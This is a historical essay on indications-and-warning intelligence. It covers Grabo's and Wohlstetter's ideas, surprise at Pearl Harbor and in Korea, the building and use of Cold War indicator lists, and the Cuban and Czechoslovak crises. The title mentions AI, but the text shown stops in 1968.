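# Indications and Warning: Lists of Warning Signs from Surprise Attack to AI

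## What an indicator list is, and the surprises that led to it (1941–1950)

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence work that tries to detect an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. Analysts write an indicator list of the steps an adversary would take before going to war, such as recalling reservists or moving fuel towards a border, and then watch for those steps. British and American intelligence officers began drawing up such lists in about 1948, when they feared a Soviet attack in Europe. Governments later adapted the method to terrorism, state collapse and cyber attack, and researchers have since produced lists of warning signs for advanced artificial intelligence.

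### The vocabulary

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Cynthia Grabo, who joined US Army intelligence soon after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and worked on warning for thirty years. Her classified textbook circulated inside the government from 1972, and a condensed public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002. It defines an indicator as a known or theoretical step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities. An indication is information that the adversary is taking that step. Analysts can write indicators at leisure in peacetime, before they have any indications.

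An entry on a warning list, such as "the army calls up its reservists", is an indicator, and it stays on the list for years whether or not anything happens. If an agent reports that the army has issued new cards to its reservists, the report is an indication, though a weak one. Grabo (1972) worked through this case in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*. The cards may mean that a call-up is coming, which could be for partial mobilisation or routine refresher training, or the army may only have changed its paperwork. Grabo called such fragments "indications of indications".

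Almost anything can serve as an indication, including a photograph, a diplomatic note, a propaganda broadcast, or the absence of something normally present. Indications can also count against an attack. Grabo, writing when Soviet and Chinese troops faced each other along their border, treated the continuing Soviet build-up there as a positive indication of preparation for war, and the lack of any mobilisation or unusual requisitioning of transport as a (probably) negative one. A Soviet offer to negotiate would be ambiguous, since it might be sincere or a way to gain time. A sign deserves less weight the more often it appears when no attack is coming, and later analysts tried to measure this as its diagnostic value.

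Warning is either strategic or tactical. Strategic warning is a judgement, made before an attack is under way, that an adversary is preparing one. Tactical warning is notice that the attack has begun or is about to arrive. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, distinguished the two by source as well as by timing. Tactical warning comes from detection devices and gives the defender a few hours at most, probably much less. Strategic warning comes from estimating what the enemy is doing and what it intends.

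The official American military dictionary of Grabo's day blurred this by defining strategic warning as notification that hostilities "may be imminent". Grabo thought the definition unrealistic. A government needs to recognize that an attack is probable, and analysts can sometimes judge this weeks or months ahead, without any idea of the date. If the government waits until an attack seems imminent, it loses that time.

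Warning can fail through a false alarm, when no attack follows the warning, or a missed warning, when an attack comes without one. Analysts who require less evidence before warning will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. False alarms are hard to count, however, because a government that heeds a warning may deter the attack, which makes the warning look mistaken. Grabo observed in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that people can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster, and that a non-event attracts no attention. Public history therefore probably overstates how often warning fails, and outsiders have no good way to check a warning analyst's claims of unseen successes.

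### Capabilities and intentions

An old military rule holds that intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what he intends to do. The rule comes from the needs of field commanders. A commander who prepares only for what he expects the enemy to do, rather than for everything the enemy can do, may not survive a wrong guess.

Grabo accepted this for the battlefield but not as a limit on national intelligence. Her first reason was a practical one, that presidents and congressional committees ask about intentions whether analysts like it or not. After a surprise, it is little consolation that the agencies had correctly noted the enemy's ability to attack.

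She also thought the rule wrongly assumed that capabilities can be counted while intentions can only be guessed. American analysts badly overestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1950s. They usually underestimated the number of troops in a build-up, and they found stocks of fuel and ammunition even harder to judge, although an army can't fight without them. Intentions are sometimes plain. Grabo gave the example of the German high command in the spring of 1944, which could hardly have doubted the purpose of the Allied armies massed in Britain. The example is slightly weaker than she suggested, because although the Germans knew an invasion was coming, they expected the main landing at the Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy.

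She observes that analysts invoke the rule selectively. They judge intentions all the time, mostly by saying nothing. If no analyst writes for months that China is about to attack the islands in the Taiwan Strait, they have in effect judged that it does not intend to. When the situation changes and a positive judgement would be uncomfortable, some of the same people start saying that intentions cannot be known.

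Grabo argued that analysts should read intention from capability. States do not ordinarily pay for a large build-up of combat power unless they expect to use it, so a sudden, expensive build-up is often the best single piece of evidence of intent. Indicator lists depend on this inference, but a state may mass troops to frighten a neighbour into concessions and attack only if the threat fails. Grabo replied that an analyst who judged such a state ready to use force was still right, even if the neighbour gave in. That seems a fair defence of the analyst, but it is less help to a government deciding whether to mobilise, since preparations for a serious threat and for a bluff can look much the same until the last days.

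### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii, with no declaration of war. For two decades Americans argued over whether negligent officers or a scheming president had let it happen. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, offered an explanation that required neither. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US military, asked how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. American codebreakers were reading top-secret Japanese messages, and Washington could foresee most of Tokyo's diplomatic moves. The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* quotes her view that the failure was "not for want of the relevant materials".

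Wohlstetter borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to the event that is coming. Noise is everything else that arrives with it, whether irrelevant, contradictory or suggestive of some other event. Before the attack, the two look alike. American officials expected Japan to strike somewhere, and they had evidence for several places, including the Philippines, Malaya and Alaska. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds Siberia and the Panama Canal. Earlier alerts had come to nothing and had made the country less vigilant. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. After the attack, the few reports that mattered were easy to pick out, which made the officers of 1941 look more foolish than they were.

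In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed surprise partly on ordinary human habits. His list of what contributes to a surprise, reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), includes contingencies that occur to no one and those that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". It also includes procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and people's failure to act until they are sure they need to, by which time it is usually too late.

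Later historians have disputed how much signal there was. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that none of the intercepted messages mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he was right, the problem was more a lack of evidence than a failure to sort it. Others doubt that better sorting would have been enough, because American officials misjudged both Japan's ability to reach Hawaii and its willingness to take the risk. Events in the Philippines support this second view. News of the attack on Pearl Harbor reached Manila some nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines, yet commanders there did not see even that news as an unambiguous sign that they were next.

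Grabo took the different view that the Americans could have avoided the disaster by using the reconnaissance aircraft they already had to search for the Japanese fleet. On her account, nobody sent the aircraft because nobody thought Hawaii was in danger, so the poor assessment caused the gap in the evidence. She asserted this in a single sentence and did not argue for it, but it reconciles Wohlstetter with Kahn, because the Americans could have found some of the missing evidence if they had expected it enough to look.

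An indicator list helps with part of this problem. The people who write it decide what will count as a signal before they know the outcome, and they can tell collectors where to look. The list doesn't help with contingencies that no one has thought of.

### Korea, 1950

Nine years later Americans were surprised again, but this time much of the evidence concerned the country that attacked and the place where it did so. North Korea had invaded the South on 25 June 1950. By October an American-led United Nations force under General Douglas MacArthur had driven the invaders back and was advancing north towards the Yalu River, the border with China.

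By Grabo's account, China used the Indian ambassador in Beijing to pass on a threat on 3 October: if American and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, it would send its own forces into the war. On 15 October President Truman and MacArthur met on Wake Island, each with an assessment that Chinese intervention was unlikely. About 26 October UN troops found Chinese soldiers in Korea, took prisoners and identified units. Early in November Chinese propaganda shifted to all-out support for the North Korean cause, while reports of a build-up in Manchuria accumulated. On 15 November the interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a judgement that Grabo called a substantial warning of major Chinese intervention, though "perhaps not as clear or loud or unequivocal as it might have been". The Chinese launched their massive offensive on 26 November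 (her 1972 handbook gives the 27th). Between the committee's judgement and the offensive, she wrote, nobody ordered a halt to the advance on the Yalu or prepared defences against even the possibility of such an attack.

Everyone involved could claim afterwards that there had been a warning. The officer at the front could point to his prisoners, the military analyst to the reports from Manchuria, and the political analyst to the message through the Indian ambassador. Grabo answered that none of this was warning in the sense that matters, because predicting an offensive does not save troops who are still caught in it. In her view, the decision-maker must know that someone has warned him and be convinced enough to act.

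An ominous phrase deep inside a long report does not meet the first condition, because a busy official may read only the opening paragraph. Nor does a statement that the enemy can attack "if he chooses", which a reader may take as reassurance that the enemy has not yet chosen. After a disaster, agencies have sometimes searched their old reports for such phrases and presented them as proof of good service. Grabo had little patience with this. She thought that if an official missed the message, the more likely reason was that no one had made it clear.

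It is hard to establish which condition failed in November 1950. Grabo conceded that nobody could say who had read the judgement of 15 November, how many believed it, or whether it influenced the President and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It may never have reached MacArthur in a form he would notice, or he may have discounted it. She believed that a single staff officer who convinced him at the right time could have significantly changed the course of events. That is possible, but it suggests that the formal warning system counted for little.

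She also used the case in the argument over capabilities. MacArthur's command assumed that China did not intend to intervene and so made no provision for the fact that it could, which is the mistake the old rule is meant to prevent. Planning against China's reported capability would have left him far better off, but he would still have prepared for too small an army, because Chinese deployments to Manchuria were probably at least double most of the estimates made at the time.

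Grabo was not a neutral witness. She had worked in the warning effort since 1949, and her account is kinder to the analysts than to the generals, although she admits that the analysts were slow to accept the build-up. Her central point holds even allowing for this bias. The offensive came a month after the first prisoners were taken and about ten days after the judgement of 15 November.

### The first lists

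By the time the Chinese attacked, American analysts had been keeping indicator lists for about two years. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (Sayle, 2025) traces the practice to the weeks after the Communist coup in Prague early in 1948, when British and American officials were looking for signs that the Red Army would move to seize Berlin. British analysts had made a "check list" for assessing Soviet intentions in East Germany and passed it to the Americans. The Americans developed a much longer list of 112 indicators and sent it to London. There the Joint Intelligence Committee, which pulled together the work of the British agencies, cut the number to 81 and approved a paper called "Indications of Russian Preparedness for War".

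Grabo placed the beginning a little later, at the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that summer. She repeated a story that Truman, faced with many conflicting reports about Soviet plans, demanded to know who was keeping track of all these indications. Neither she nor Sayle vouched for the story.

Indicator lists start from the steps an attacker cannot avoid. Grabo explained that any state going to war must at least supply its forces for combat, move them or put them on alert, and issue the order to attack. It will probably do more. Most governments prepare their own people for a war and perhaps try to prepare world opinion, and a government that expects a long war may start shifting its economy beforehand. Much of this is bulky, slow and hard to hide completely. If analysts work out the steps in advance and describe them specifically enough, the people who gather information know what to look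 for, and a report that would otherwise pass as routine can be matched to an item on the list. The lists are long because they need this detail. A list might have a dozen or more entries for mobilisation instead of one, each naming a single action within it.

Such a list can be no better than its writers' understanding of the enemy. The early lists treated the Communist world as a single bloc and made little attempt to distinguish what the Soviet Union would do before a war from what China or North Korea would do. The analysts had begun with a Soviet move on Berlin in mind, but the war started with a North Korean attack in Korea.

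By early 1949, more than a year before the North Korean attack, at least two small American groups, one under the CIA and one in Army intelligence, were compiling indications from both Europe and Asia. By the spring of 1950, Grabo recalled, both were gravely concerned that the bloc was preparing aggressive action "in one or more areas". She made a more specific claim in the same handbook, that analysts using the method had correctly forecast the North Korean attack, but in 1987 she wrote that the invasion caught the intelligence agencies "largely by surprise". The most likely explanation is that a few analysts were alarmed and most of their colleagues were not. The two groups sent informal reports to a short list of readers, and Grabo thought that probably no policymaker ever saw one.

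## How the early lists were built and watched (1950–1962)

The Korean War turned indications work from a sideline for a few analysts into an established activity with written rules, a permanent staff and allied partners. Two Americans who did the work left detailed accounts of it. Thomas Patton wrote a secret paper in 1959, while the system was still taking shape. Grabo wrote thirteen years later and was much more disillusioned.

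### Choosing the items

By Grabo's account, analysts compiling a list used logic and long precedent to work out what any country has to do before it fights, but this yielded only general entries. They made the entries specific by studying the adversary's military doctrine. Once they learned how Soviet planners meant to use airborne troops, or to protect city dwellers in a nuclear war, they could describe the preparations closely enough for a collector to recognize them. Most improvements to the lists over two decades came from this kind of study.

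The third source was what the adversary had done in a recent war or crisis. Grabo preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because when a crisis ends peacefully, nobody can be sure which of the observed moves were preparations for war. She also preferred recent ones, since armies change. She counted only a dozen or so in twenty years that were worth an analyst's study, and they involved Korean, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arab, Israeli and Soviet forces, so analysts had few examples from any one army.

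Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, set out five questions for deciding what belonged on a list:

- Which steps must the Soviets and their allies take to prepare for an early major war?
- Which of those steps imply so great a national commitment that they would probably follow only a decision to fight?
- Given the information that collectors can get, what will analysts accept as evidence that a step is under way?
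- During a crisis, how can analysts tell precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack?
- Which actions would show that Soviet leaders were in the middle of a decision, possibly about war?

An airfield-building programme might pass the first test and fail the second, since countries build airfields for many reasons. Telling precaution from preparation for attack is probably the hardest of the five. Soviet bomber forces went on increased alert during the Iraq–Lebanon crisis of 1958. In *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* (1961), a formal estimate, American intelligence agencies presumed that Moscow had wanted to deter the West and be ready in case of war. But a bomber force about to attack would have taken many of the same steps.

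Patton's colleagues then sorted the items into four time phases. Long-range items were actions that built up the military capabilities a general war would require, whether or not anyone had decided to fight one. Medium-range items were actions that prepared the country or its forces for any eventuality, or that followed a decision for war but came before specific operational orders. Short-range items were actions that alerted forces or moved them into position, either to attack or to meet an expected American attack. Immediate items came with the attack or just before it, and in practice analysts often merged them with the short-range group. The phases were meant to show roughly how much time was left. If reports began to cluster among the urgent and costly items, the Soviet state was probably committing itself to war.

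When Patton wrote, he was still planning four kinds of list for the finished items. A general list would state the main expected actions in broad terms. Functional lists would give much more detail, with a separate one for each activity, such as ground forces, civil defence, military medicine or the weather service.

Source lists would turn these into things that a particular observer might notice. American embassy staff in Moscow could look on their daily rounds for closed subway stations and for fire engines missing from their usual places. Either might confirm a suspicion that the last stage of civil defence preparations had begun. Travellers on Soviet railways would have a list of things to look for from the train. Target lists would name units and installations where a certain activity, or in some cases any activity, would matter. One example was an air transport unit whose only job,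 analysts suspected, was to carry nuclear weapons to the operational commands.

Patton admitted that this ambitious scheme mainly reflected a lack of information, particularly about the main Soviet weapons. Analysts who couldn't watch the bombers and missiles had to look for signs of war in subway stations and clinics. For the same reason, he wanted the lists to include minor signs, which together might reveal a major step that nobody had seen.

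### What a blank entry means

Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets "must take" before they are ready for war, whereas Grabo required only that the adversary "should or may" take it. The two definitions lead to different conclusions when an entry on the list stays blank. An analyst can conclude that an enemy who has not taken a necessary step is not ready, but an enemy may skip a step that is only likely and still be ready.

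When nobody reports a step, analysts can rarely be sure that the enemy has not taken it. Suppose that collectors notice a step half the time it is taken, and that in peacetime there is a one-in-ten chance that the Soviets take it for some harmless reason. If they must take the step before attacking, the chance of no report is 50 per cent before an attack and 95 per cent otherwise, so the lack of a report should cut the analyst's odds of war roughly in half. If they would take it before only four attacks in ten, the chance of no report before an attack rises to 80 per cent, and the lack of a report should cut the odds by only about a sixth.

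Patton's own working assumptions weaken his definition. He wanted analysts to assume that Moscow might decide on war without the military capability that Americans would consider necessary. In that case, a list of what the Soviets must do only records what Americans think they must do. The agencies conceded in *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US* that, without access to Soviet war plans, they could not know which preparations Moscow thought essential, and that the absence of any one preparation would not prove that the Soviets considered themselves unready.

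Grabo was also cautious because even a major crisis, with national mobilisation and a large commitment of forces, may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full list. Even the best collectors can expect to see only some of those. Analysts should therefore expect a mostly blank list on the eve of war as well as in peacetime. Her looser definition is more realistic, but it leaves analysts with fewer grounds for reassurance.

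### The Watch Committee's week

Late in 1949 the American agencies each named two "Check List officers" to follow the evidence on listed items and confer informally, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*. Within weeks of the outbreak of war in Korea, the Army was chairing a more formal weekly interagency meeting. By January 1951 this had become the Watch Committee, which was responsible for alerting the government if the Communist powers meant to start a war. The committee acquired a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, in 1954.

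The center had a staff of 25 by 1959, with an intelligence officer on duty around the clock. The committee consisted of generals and senior colonels from the main agencies, under the deputy director of central intelligence. Patton described a weekly cycle that ran from Friday to Friday. The center and the agencies screened incoming information until noon on Monday. That afternoon the staff drew up a provisional agenda and sent it out by teletype, and on Tuesday each agency held a "pre-watch" meeting to select material. The committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. That afternoon members cleared them with their chiefs, and the center sent them to officials around the world. On Thursday analysts and the staff revised the longer report that set out the evidence, and the printed version went out on Friday morning.

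Patton admitted that this was ponderous, but he thought it good practice for emergencies. People who argued over minor points every week could agree quickly on an urgent one, and the committee had sometimes sent a conclusion to the White House within an hour of being called to meet.

In this routine, analysts used the lists to decide what to look for next. When several reports seemed to fit a pattern of preparation, they consulted the list for other steps in that pattern and asked collectors in the field to look for them. Finding those steps strengthened the case for a warning. Patton wanted officials to hear from analysts early and often, starting with a general sense of unease. Analysts would then issue a conditional warning, naming further steps that would mean war might be imminent, and an unconditional one only when they were convinced. The method worked best against a surprise attack.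 The list gave little help in a long local confrontation, where the troops were already in place and analysts had to judge whether leaders had decided to use them.

People inside the system disagreed about the effects of so much joint deliberation. Patton valued it as a safeguard against false alarms. He favoured a small group of specialists who would look at everything with war in mind, but he conceded that such people became "enthusiasts, if not zealots". He believed that having to persuade the other agencies restrained them, and that the system had reduced the number of false scares in Washington.

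Grabo, who worked at the center, saw that an analyst there with a dissenting view needed the agreement of people in larger agencies who had often already published a different opinion. The center didn't have its own printing shop or its own line to collectors overseas. Good analysts left, and she wrote that the best minds in intelligence "do not tarry in the warning system". Patton and Grabo may both have been right, since a process that filters out mistaken alarms will also filter out some correct ones that only a minority believes.

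The watchers also needed to know what their own side was doing. A Soviet alert might be a response to an American exercise, and an analyst who didn't know about the exercise could mistake it for preparation to attack. In 1954 the National Security Council, the president's chief forum for defence and foreign policy, ordered that the committee receive information on significant American operations. Grabo found that the order did not work well. Before North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in 1968, most analysts did not know the ship was off the North Korean coast, so they had little reason to report a small oddity in North Korean naval activity.

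Some officers hoped to make the process more mechanical. At the US air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, intelligence staff kept a wall-mounted board with a place for each indicator. As they plugged in reports against an indicator, its colour changed from yellow to red and then to black. After six months they photographed the board and started a new one. G. G. Crean, the chairman of Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, inspected it in March 1954 and was unimpressed. The staff gave every report equal weight, and a plug could not represent a political situation. Reports also piled up without being reassessed. Crean pointed out that the whole board could turn black without war breaking out, because the board could not show what Soviet leaders intended.

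Patton had similar doubts about proposals for an electronic device that would add up weighted reports and give a "temperature" reading. He wrote that the reports were uncertain and the weights would be even more uncertain. But he did not want to rule out machines forever, because more and more of the important evidence was technical fragments, such as radar signals, that people found hard to piece together.

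### The British and Canadian systems

The British and Canadians built smaller systems. From 1950 the Joint Intelligence Committee in London produced a regular review of events around the Soviet perimeter, and the first of its four stated purposes was to identify signs of Soviet preparation for war. The equivalent committee in Ottawa adopted an "Indications Project" in December 1953. Its planners drew up two master lists with hundreds of indicators, one for growing Soviet preparedness and one for an imminent war or attack on North America. Each research officer would keep a copy, record anything that matched an item on a filing card, mark the card "urgent" and send it to a central staff. A trial began in May 1954, with a weekly briefing for the committee.

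Canadian military intelligence objected that Canada had few sources of its own, so much of the work would duplicate American work, and would be late. Crean saw this dependence as a reason to organize. Canada shared an air defence system with the United States, and he feared that commanders in Colorado Springs might order an alert before officials in Ottawa had seen the intelligence behind it. He wanted the allies to exchange urgent reports without waiting for their governments to consult.

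This idea led to the Tripartite Intelligence Alerts Agreement. The three governments concluded it through an informal exchange of letters after the Americans accepted the proposals in May 1957, according to *Tripartite Alerts Agreement*, the University of Toronto's collection of the documents. Much remained to be settled, as Sayle shows in *The Next War*. An American team arrived in London that October to discuss communications and found that neither ally was ready. In 1958 the three agreed that urgent messages would carry the prefix ALE, for "alert", then discovered that they meant different things by the word. That June the British and Canadians put forward their indicator lists so that all three countries could work from a common one. By 1972, Grabo reported, the three had agreed on joint lists and were reviewing them periodically.

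The allies also worried about being misled by American actions. According to a 1957 American estimate, the United States might send reconnaissance aircraft over Soviet territory in a crisis, and the flights could raise tension or even provoke an attack. The Canadians saw that officials in Ottawa and London might then take Soviet reactions to the flights as indications of war. Crean asked for advance notice of such operations.

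### How the lists aged

During the 1950s, analysts and overseas commands wrote separate lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia, mostly for their own use. From the end of the decade, the American agencies tried to replace these with single lists that they had all approved. After the Soviet Union and China fell out, the agencies kept separate lists for the two countries. Patton warned that lists often went out of date quickly.

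By the time Grabo wrote, analysts had dropped Patton's time phases from most lists because they found that they could not say in advance how long before an attack a given step would come. A new military road, for example, might be a precaution for the distant future or something the army meant to use as soon as possible. Some preparations, such as a programme to build submarines, took so many years that they gave almost no indication of whether war would come at any particular date, and analysts deleted a number of these from the lists altogether.

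Steps expected in the last days before an attack could also come early. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May. Before suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956, the Soviets completed all their preparations in a few days. An analyst who trusted the phases might have expected an invasion too soon in 1968 and too late in 1956. Reports also arrived slowly, so a step that looked new might have been under way for weeks. Analysts still had to judge timing, but they now did so when they interpreted the reports.

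Ballistic missiles undermined the lists more, because they eliminated many of the steps that analysts watched for. In 1954 American agencies had expected between thirty days and six months of warning if the Soviet Union mobilised before a full-scale attack. Patton reported in 1959 that nobody had yet written a satisfactory list for missiles. In their 1961 estimate, the agencies saw "virtually no chance" of advance warning from ground-launched missiles. Crews could probably ready an intercontinental missile within a few hours, with very little movement to notice.

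The same estimate compared the prospects for other preparations.

| Soviet preparation | Chance that the agencies would detect it in time | What detection would show |
|---|---|---|
| Readying ground-launched missiles | Virtually none | Probably a good sign of intent and timing |
| Sending about 500 bombers and tankers through Arctic bases | Better than even | An attack might be imminent, though it could be practice |
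| Launching 150–200 bombers and tankers | Probably too low to give warning | Much the same, if anyone saw it |
| Sending all missile submarines to sea | Small at departure, fair as they neared the US coast | Grounds for an alert and a closer search |
| Raising air defences | Very good | Tension, but not whether Moscow meant to attack or defend |
| Sheltering or evacuating Moscow and other large cities | Very good | Support for other signs, but a poor guide to timing |

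The preparations that the agencies were most likely to see were the weakest evidence of a coming attack. A country might raise its air defences because it feared attack, or because it was about to attack and expected retaliation. Final preparations by the strike force would have been much stronger evidence, but they would come so late that a warning might not reach anyone in time. The agencies thought they could probably report increased Soviet readiness, and a possible intent to attack, at least a few days ahead. They expected to be able to call an attack probable at most a few hours ahead, if at all.

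The Soviets could weaken an indicator further by making the activity routine. American analysts watched for bombers flying to Arctic bases, from which they could reach more of the United States. If large numbers began flying there regularly, the flights would no longer stand out. Regular submarine patrols off the American coast would have the same effect.

The agencies still expected some physical signs. Because retaliation would follow so soon after a first strike, the Soviets would have to prepare their defences and protect their people beforehand. But if Moscow became able to destroy American nuclear forces in a single missile attack, it could skip much of this preparation. In the meantime, analysts would have to rely more on political evidence, which was more ambiguous.

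### What people did with the lists

In theory, every military attaché abroad carried a list and every analyst at headquarters checked incoming reports against one. Grabo found that attachés treated the list as one more document to keep in the safe, if they had received it at all. She thought an attaché who did read it would rightly find that he could never observe many of the items and that the rest were too general to help him. He would already have a better sense of what was abnormal in his own area than the list could give him, and when he had something important to report, it would rarely fit a category. In a crisis he needed headquarters to tell him exactly what to look for and where, and to spare him routine requests. Patton's lists for particular observers were meant to meet part of this need. More than a decade later, Grabo still thought that lists for particular cities were promising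 and that most of the work on them remained to be done.

Analysts at headquarters rarely looked at their lists either. Those who had helped write one knew it almost by heart, and in quiet times they learned little from it. A list became useful perhaps twice a decade, when a real crisis developed. An analyst could then go through it to sort out which steps had occurred, which had not, and which there was no information on. Where information was missing, the analyst might think to ask people in the field, for example, whether the army had begun requisitioning civilian trucks.

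She wrote that "the mere ticking off of items" had never yet given anyone a warning, and she did not believe it ever would. She based this on her own experience and gave no count of how often people had opened their lists. But she believed strongly in the wider method, so she had little reason to play down its best-known tool.

She thought the greatest benefit came from writing the list. Specialists who knew how an army's fuel supply or reserve system worked had to sit down with warning analysts, who understood how wars begin but often didn't know such details, and think through what the adversary would do. Beginners learned the most, but experienced analysts always learned something too. Even if everyone had then put the list away, she wrote, the time would probably not have been wasted.

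Grabo also advised against filing reports under the items on the list, because the analyst would end up with many empty folders and many reports that fit none of them. A report that a front-line company had received maps of the territory across the border would be alarming even without its own folder, and the war would probably start before the analyst had time to file it.

She trusted chronologies more than any other tool, and *Anticipating Surprise* describes how to keep one. The analyst briefly records every fact, rumour or oddity that might bear on an attack, under the date it happened, not the date it was reported. The analyst also includes actions by their own side, since these may explain what the adversary did. This can reveal that seemingly unrelated events began in the same week, which may indicate when a government made its decision. Unlike a list, a chronology has room for things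 that nobody thought of beforehand. Few analysts kept one because it took a great deal of time, which they didn't have in a fast-moving crisis, when it would have helped most.

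## Three tests of the lists: Cuba, Czechoslovakia and the Middle East (1962–1978)

Crises in Cuba, Czechoslovakia and the Middle East tested the lists between 1962 and 1973. All three surprised most American intelligence agencies, although the agencies had been watching the countries involved.

### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships began arriving in Cuba in unusual numbers. On 29 August an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed anti-aircraft missile sites under construction there. On 11 September the Soviet news agency TASS said that all the weapons going to Cuba were "designed exclusively for defensive purposes" and that Moscow had "no need" to deploy its missiles to any other country. Grabo later used the statement as an example of political deception.

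Eight days later the American agencies gave their own explanation in a formal estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They believed that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming Fidel Castro's government to deter an American attempt to overthrow it. The Soviets might later be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or short-range missiles, which they could still describe as defensive. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles would give them a considerable military advantage, but the agencies thought a submarine base was more likely, and wrote that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". It would mean that Moscow was willing to take far greater risks with the United States than before.

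A cable from the day before, *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, summarized the same reasoning: the risk of American intervention made the missiles unlikely unless Soviet policy had changed radically, and nothing indicated that it had. The cable also acknowledged that the Soviets might be able to hide what came next once the anti-aircraft missiles were working. John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to protect something more valuable. The CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* records that he was on his honeymoon in France from 23 August to 23 September, so he could press his view only by cable.

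On 14 October a U-2 photographed medium-range missiles in western Cuba. Within days the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) counted eight launchers and sixteen missiles with a range of 1,020 nautical miles, and judged them ready for use. They were probably the missiles that sources had reported moving into the area in September, the same month the agencies called such a deployment unlikely.

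The lists that Patton and Grabo described covered the steps before a Soviet attack, or before fighting in particular places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait. Neither described a list for a Soviet missile base overseas, which was not necessarily a step towards attack. Some items on the general lists would still have applied, such as the movement of troops and missile units inside the Soviet Union, but collectors saw almost nothing there. Grabo wrote that not even a rumour reached the West when the Soviets assembled thousands of combat troops, with tanks and the equipment for whole missile regiments. Analysts noticed the expedition only because it had to travel by sea.

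In November 1962, the CIA officer Richard Lehman wrote a review of the agency's performance, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962). He reasoned that Moscow must have made its decision by the spring, but the only trace of those early preparations that anyone had yet found was a single intercepted personal message of 11 April.

In the September estimate, the agencies considered the possibility of missiles and gave a sensible reason for doubting it, and Grabo agreed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had badly miscalculated. But an estimate that relies on precedent will fail when a government does something for the first time. She cited a post-mortem that attributed the error to a misreading of Khrushchev's priorities, since he must have wanted to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons badly enough to take the risk. The Americans still had time to respond because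 they kept photographing the island after judging that the missiles were unlikely to be there.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Six years later the Soviets hid much less. In January 1968 the Czechoslovak Communist Party chose a new leader, Alexander Dubček, who freed the press and began market reforms. Moscow was openly alarmed. By the end of May, about nine divisions had gathered just north and east of the country, according to Thomas Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1995), a classified history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Through the summer, Moscow and its allies gave a series of reasons for the troops' presence.

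| Date in 1968 | What observers could see | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May | Soviet units mobilise and move to the border | Exercises due in June, announced on 24 May |
| 18–30 June | Troops from four countries rehearse a three-pronged invasion of Czechoslovakia | An exercise in which Czech troops play the part of NATO |
| To mid-July | The troops do not go home | None needed at first, as the exercise had only just ended |
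| From 23 July | Large movements along the Czech border and in the western Soviet Union, later in Poland and East Germany | A supply exercise, extended on 30 July |
| From 10 August | Forces remain around the country | A communications exercise |

Some of the invading units had been at the border since 7–8 May, and one regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to return it. By August, the army had been ready to invade for so long that analysts could learn nothing new from its readiness.

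By mid-July, Grabo recalled, the analysts had split into two groups. One group doubted that force could reverse the changes in Prague. It thought the Soviet Union had matured since crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 and would not damage its relations with Washington and Western Communist parties by invading. It therefore read the troop movements as pressure on Dubček. The other group believed that Moscow could not tolerate losing Czechoslovakia and would use whatever means it needed, so it read the same movements as preparations for an invasion. Further reports of troop movements could not settle the argument, because both groups expected them.

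In mid-July the leaders of the French and Italian Communist parties, whose good opinion was supposed to restrain the Soviets, hurried to Moscow to plead against an invasion and came home without any assurance. The first group should have given this evidence more weight.

In early August the Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders met and reached a shaky agreement. American intelligence had just concluded that the troops were highly ready to invade. When no invasion came, Grabo wrote, "a letdown occurred", and reports began to put less stress on the danger, although Soviet capability was still growing. She thought it possible that the Soviet military had always planned to invade on 20 August and that the Americans had expected the invasion too early.

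That night fifteen or sixteen Soviet divisions crossed the border with smaller allied contingents. The press called the invasion a complete surprise, but Johnson disagreed. David McManis, the deputy chief of the White House Situation Room, and Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, had privately agreed that an invasion was likely. On 19 August McManis told Rostow that it looked imminent. Rostow raised it at the president's lunch the next day, where the director of the CIA said he thought the Soviets had decided to move. So the White House had an informal last-minute warning, though the agencies had published no formal one. Johnson doubted that a NATO alert would have achieved anything, since NATO was not going to fight for Czechoslovakia.

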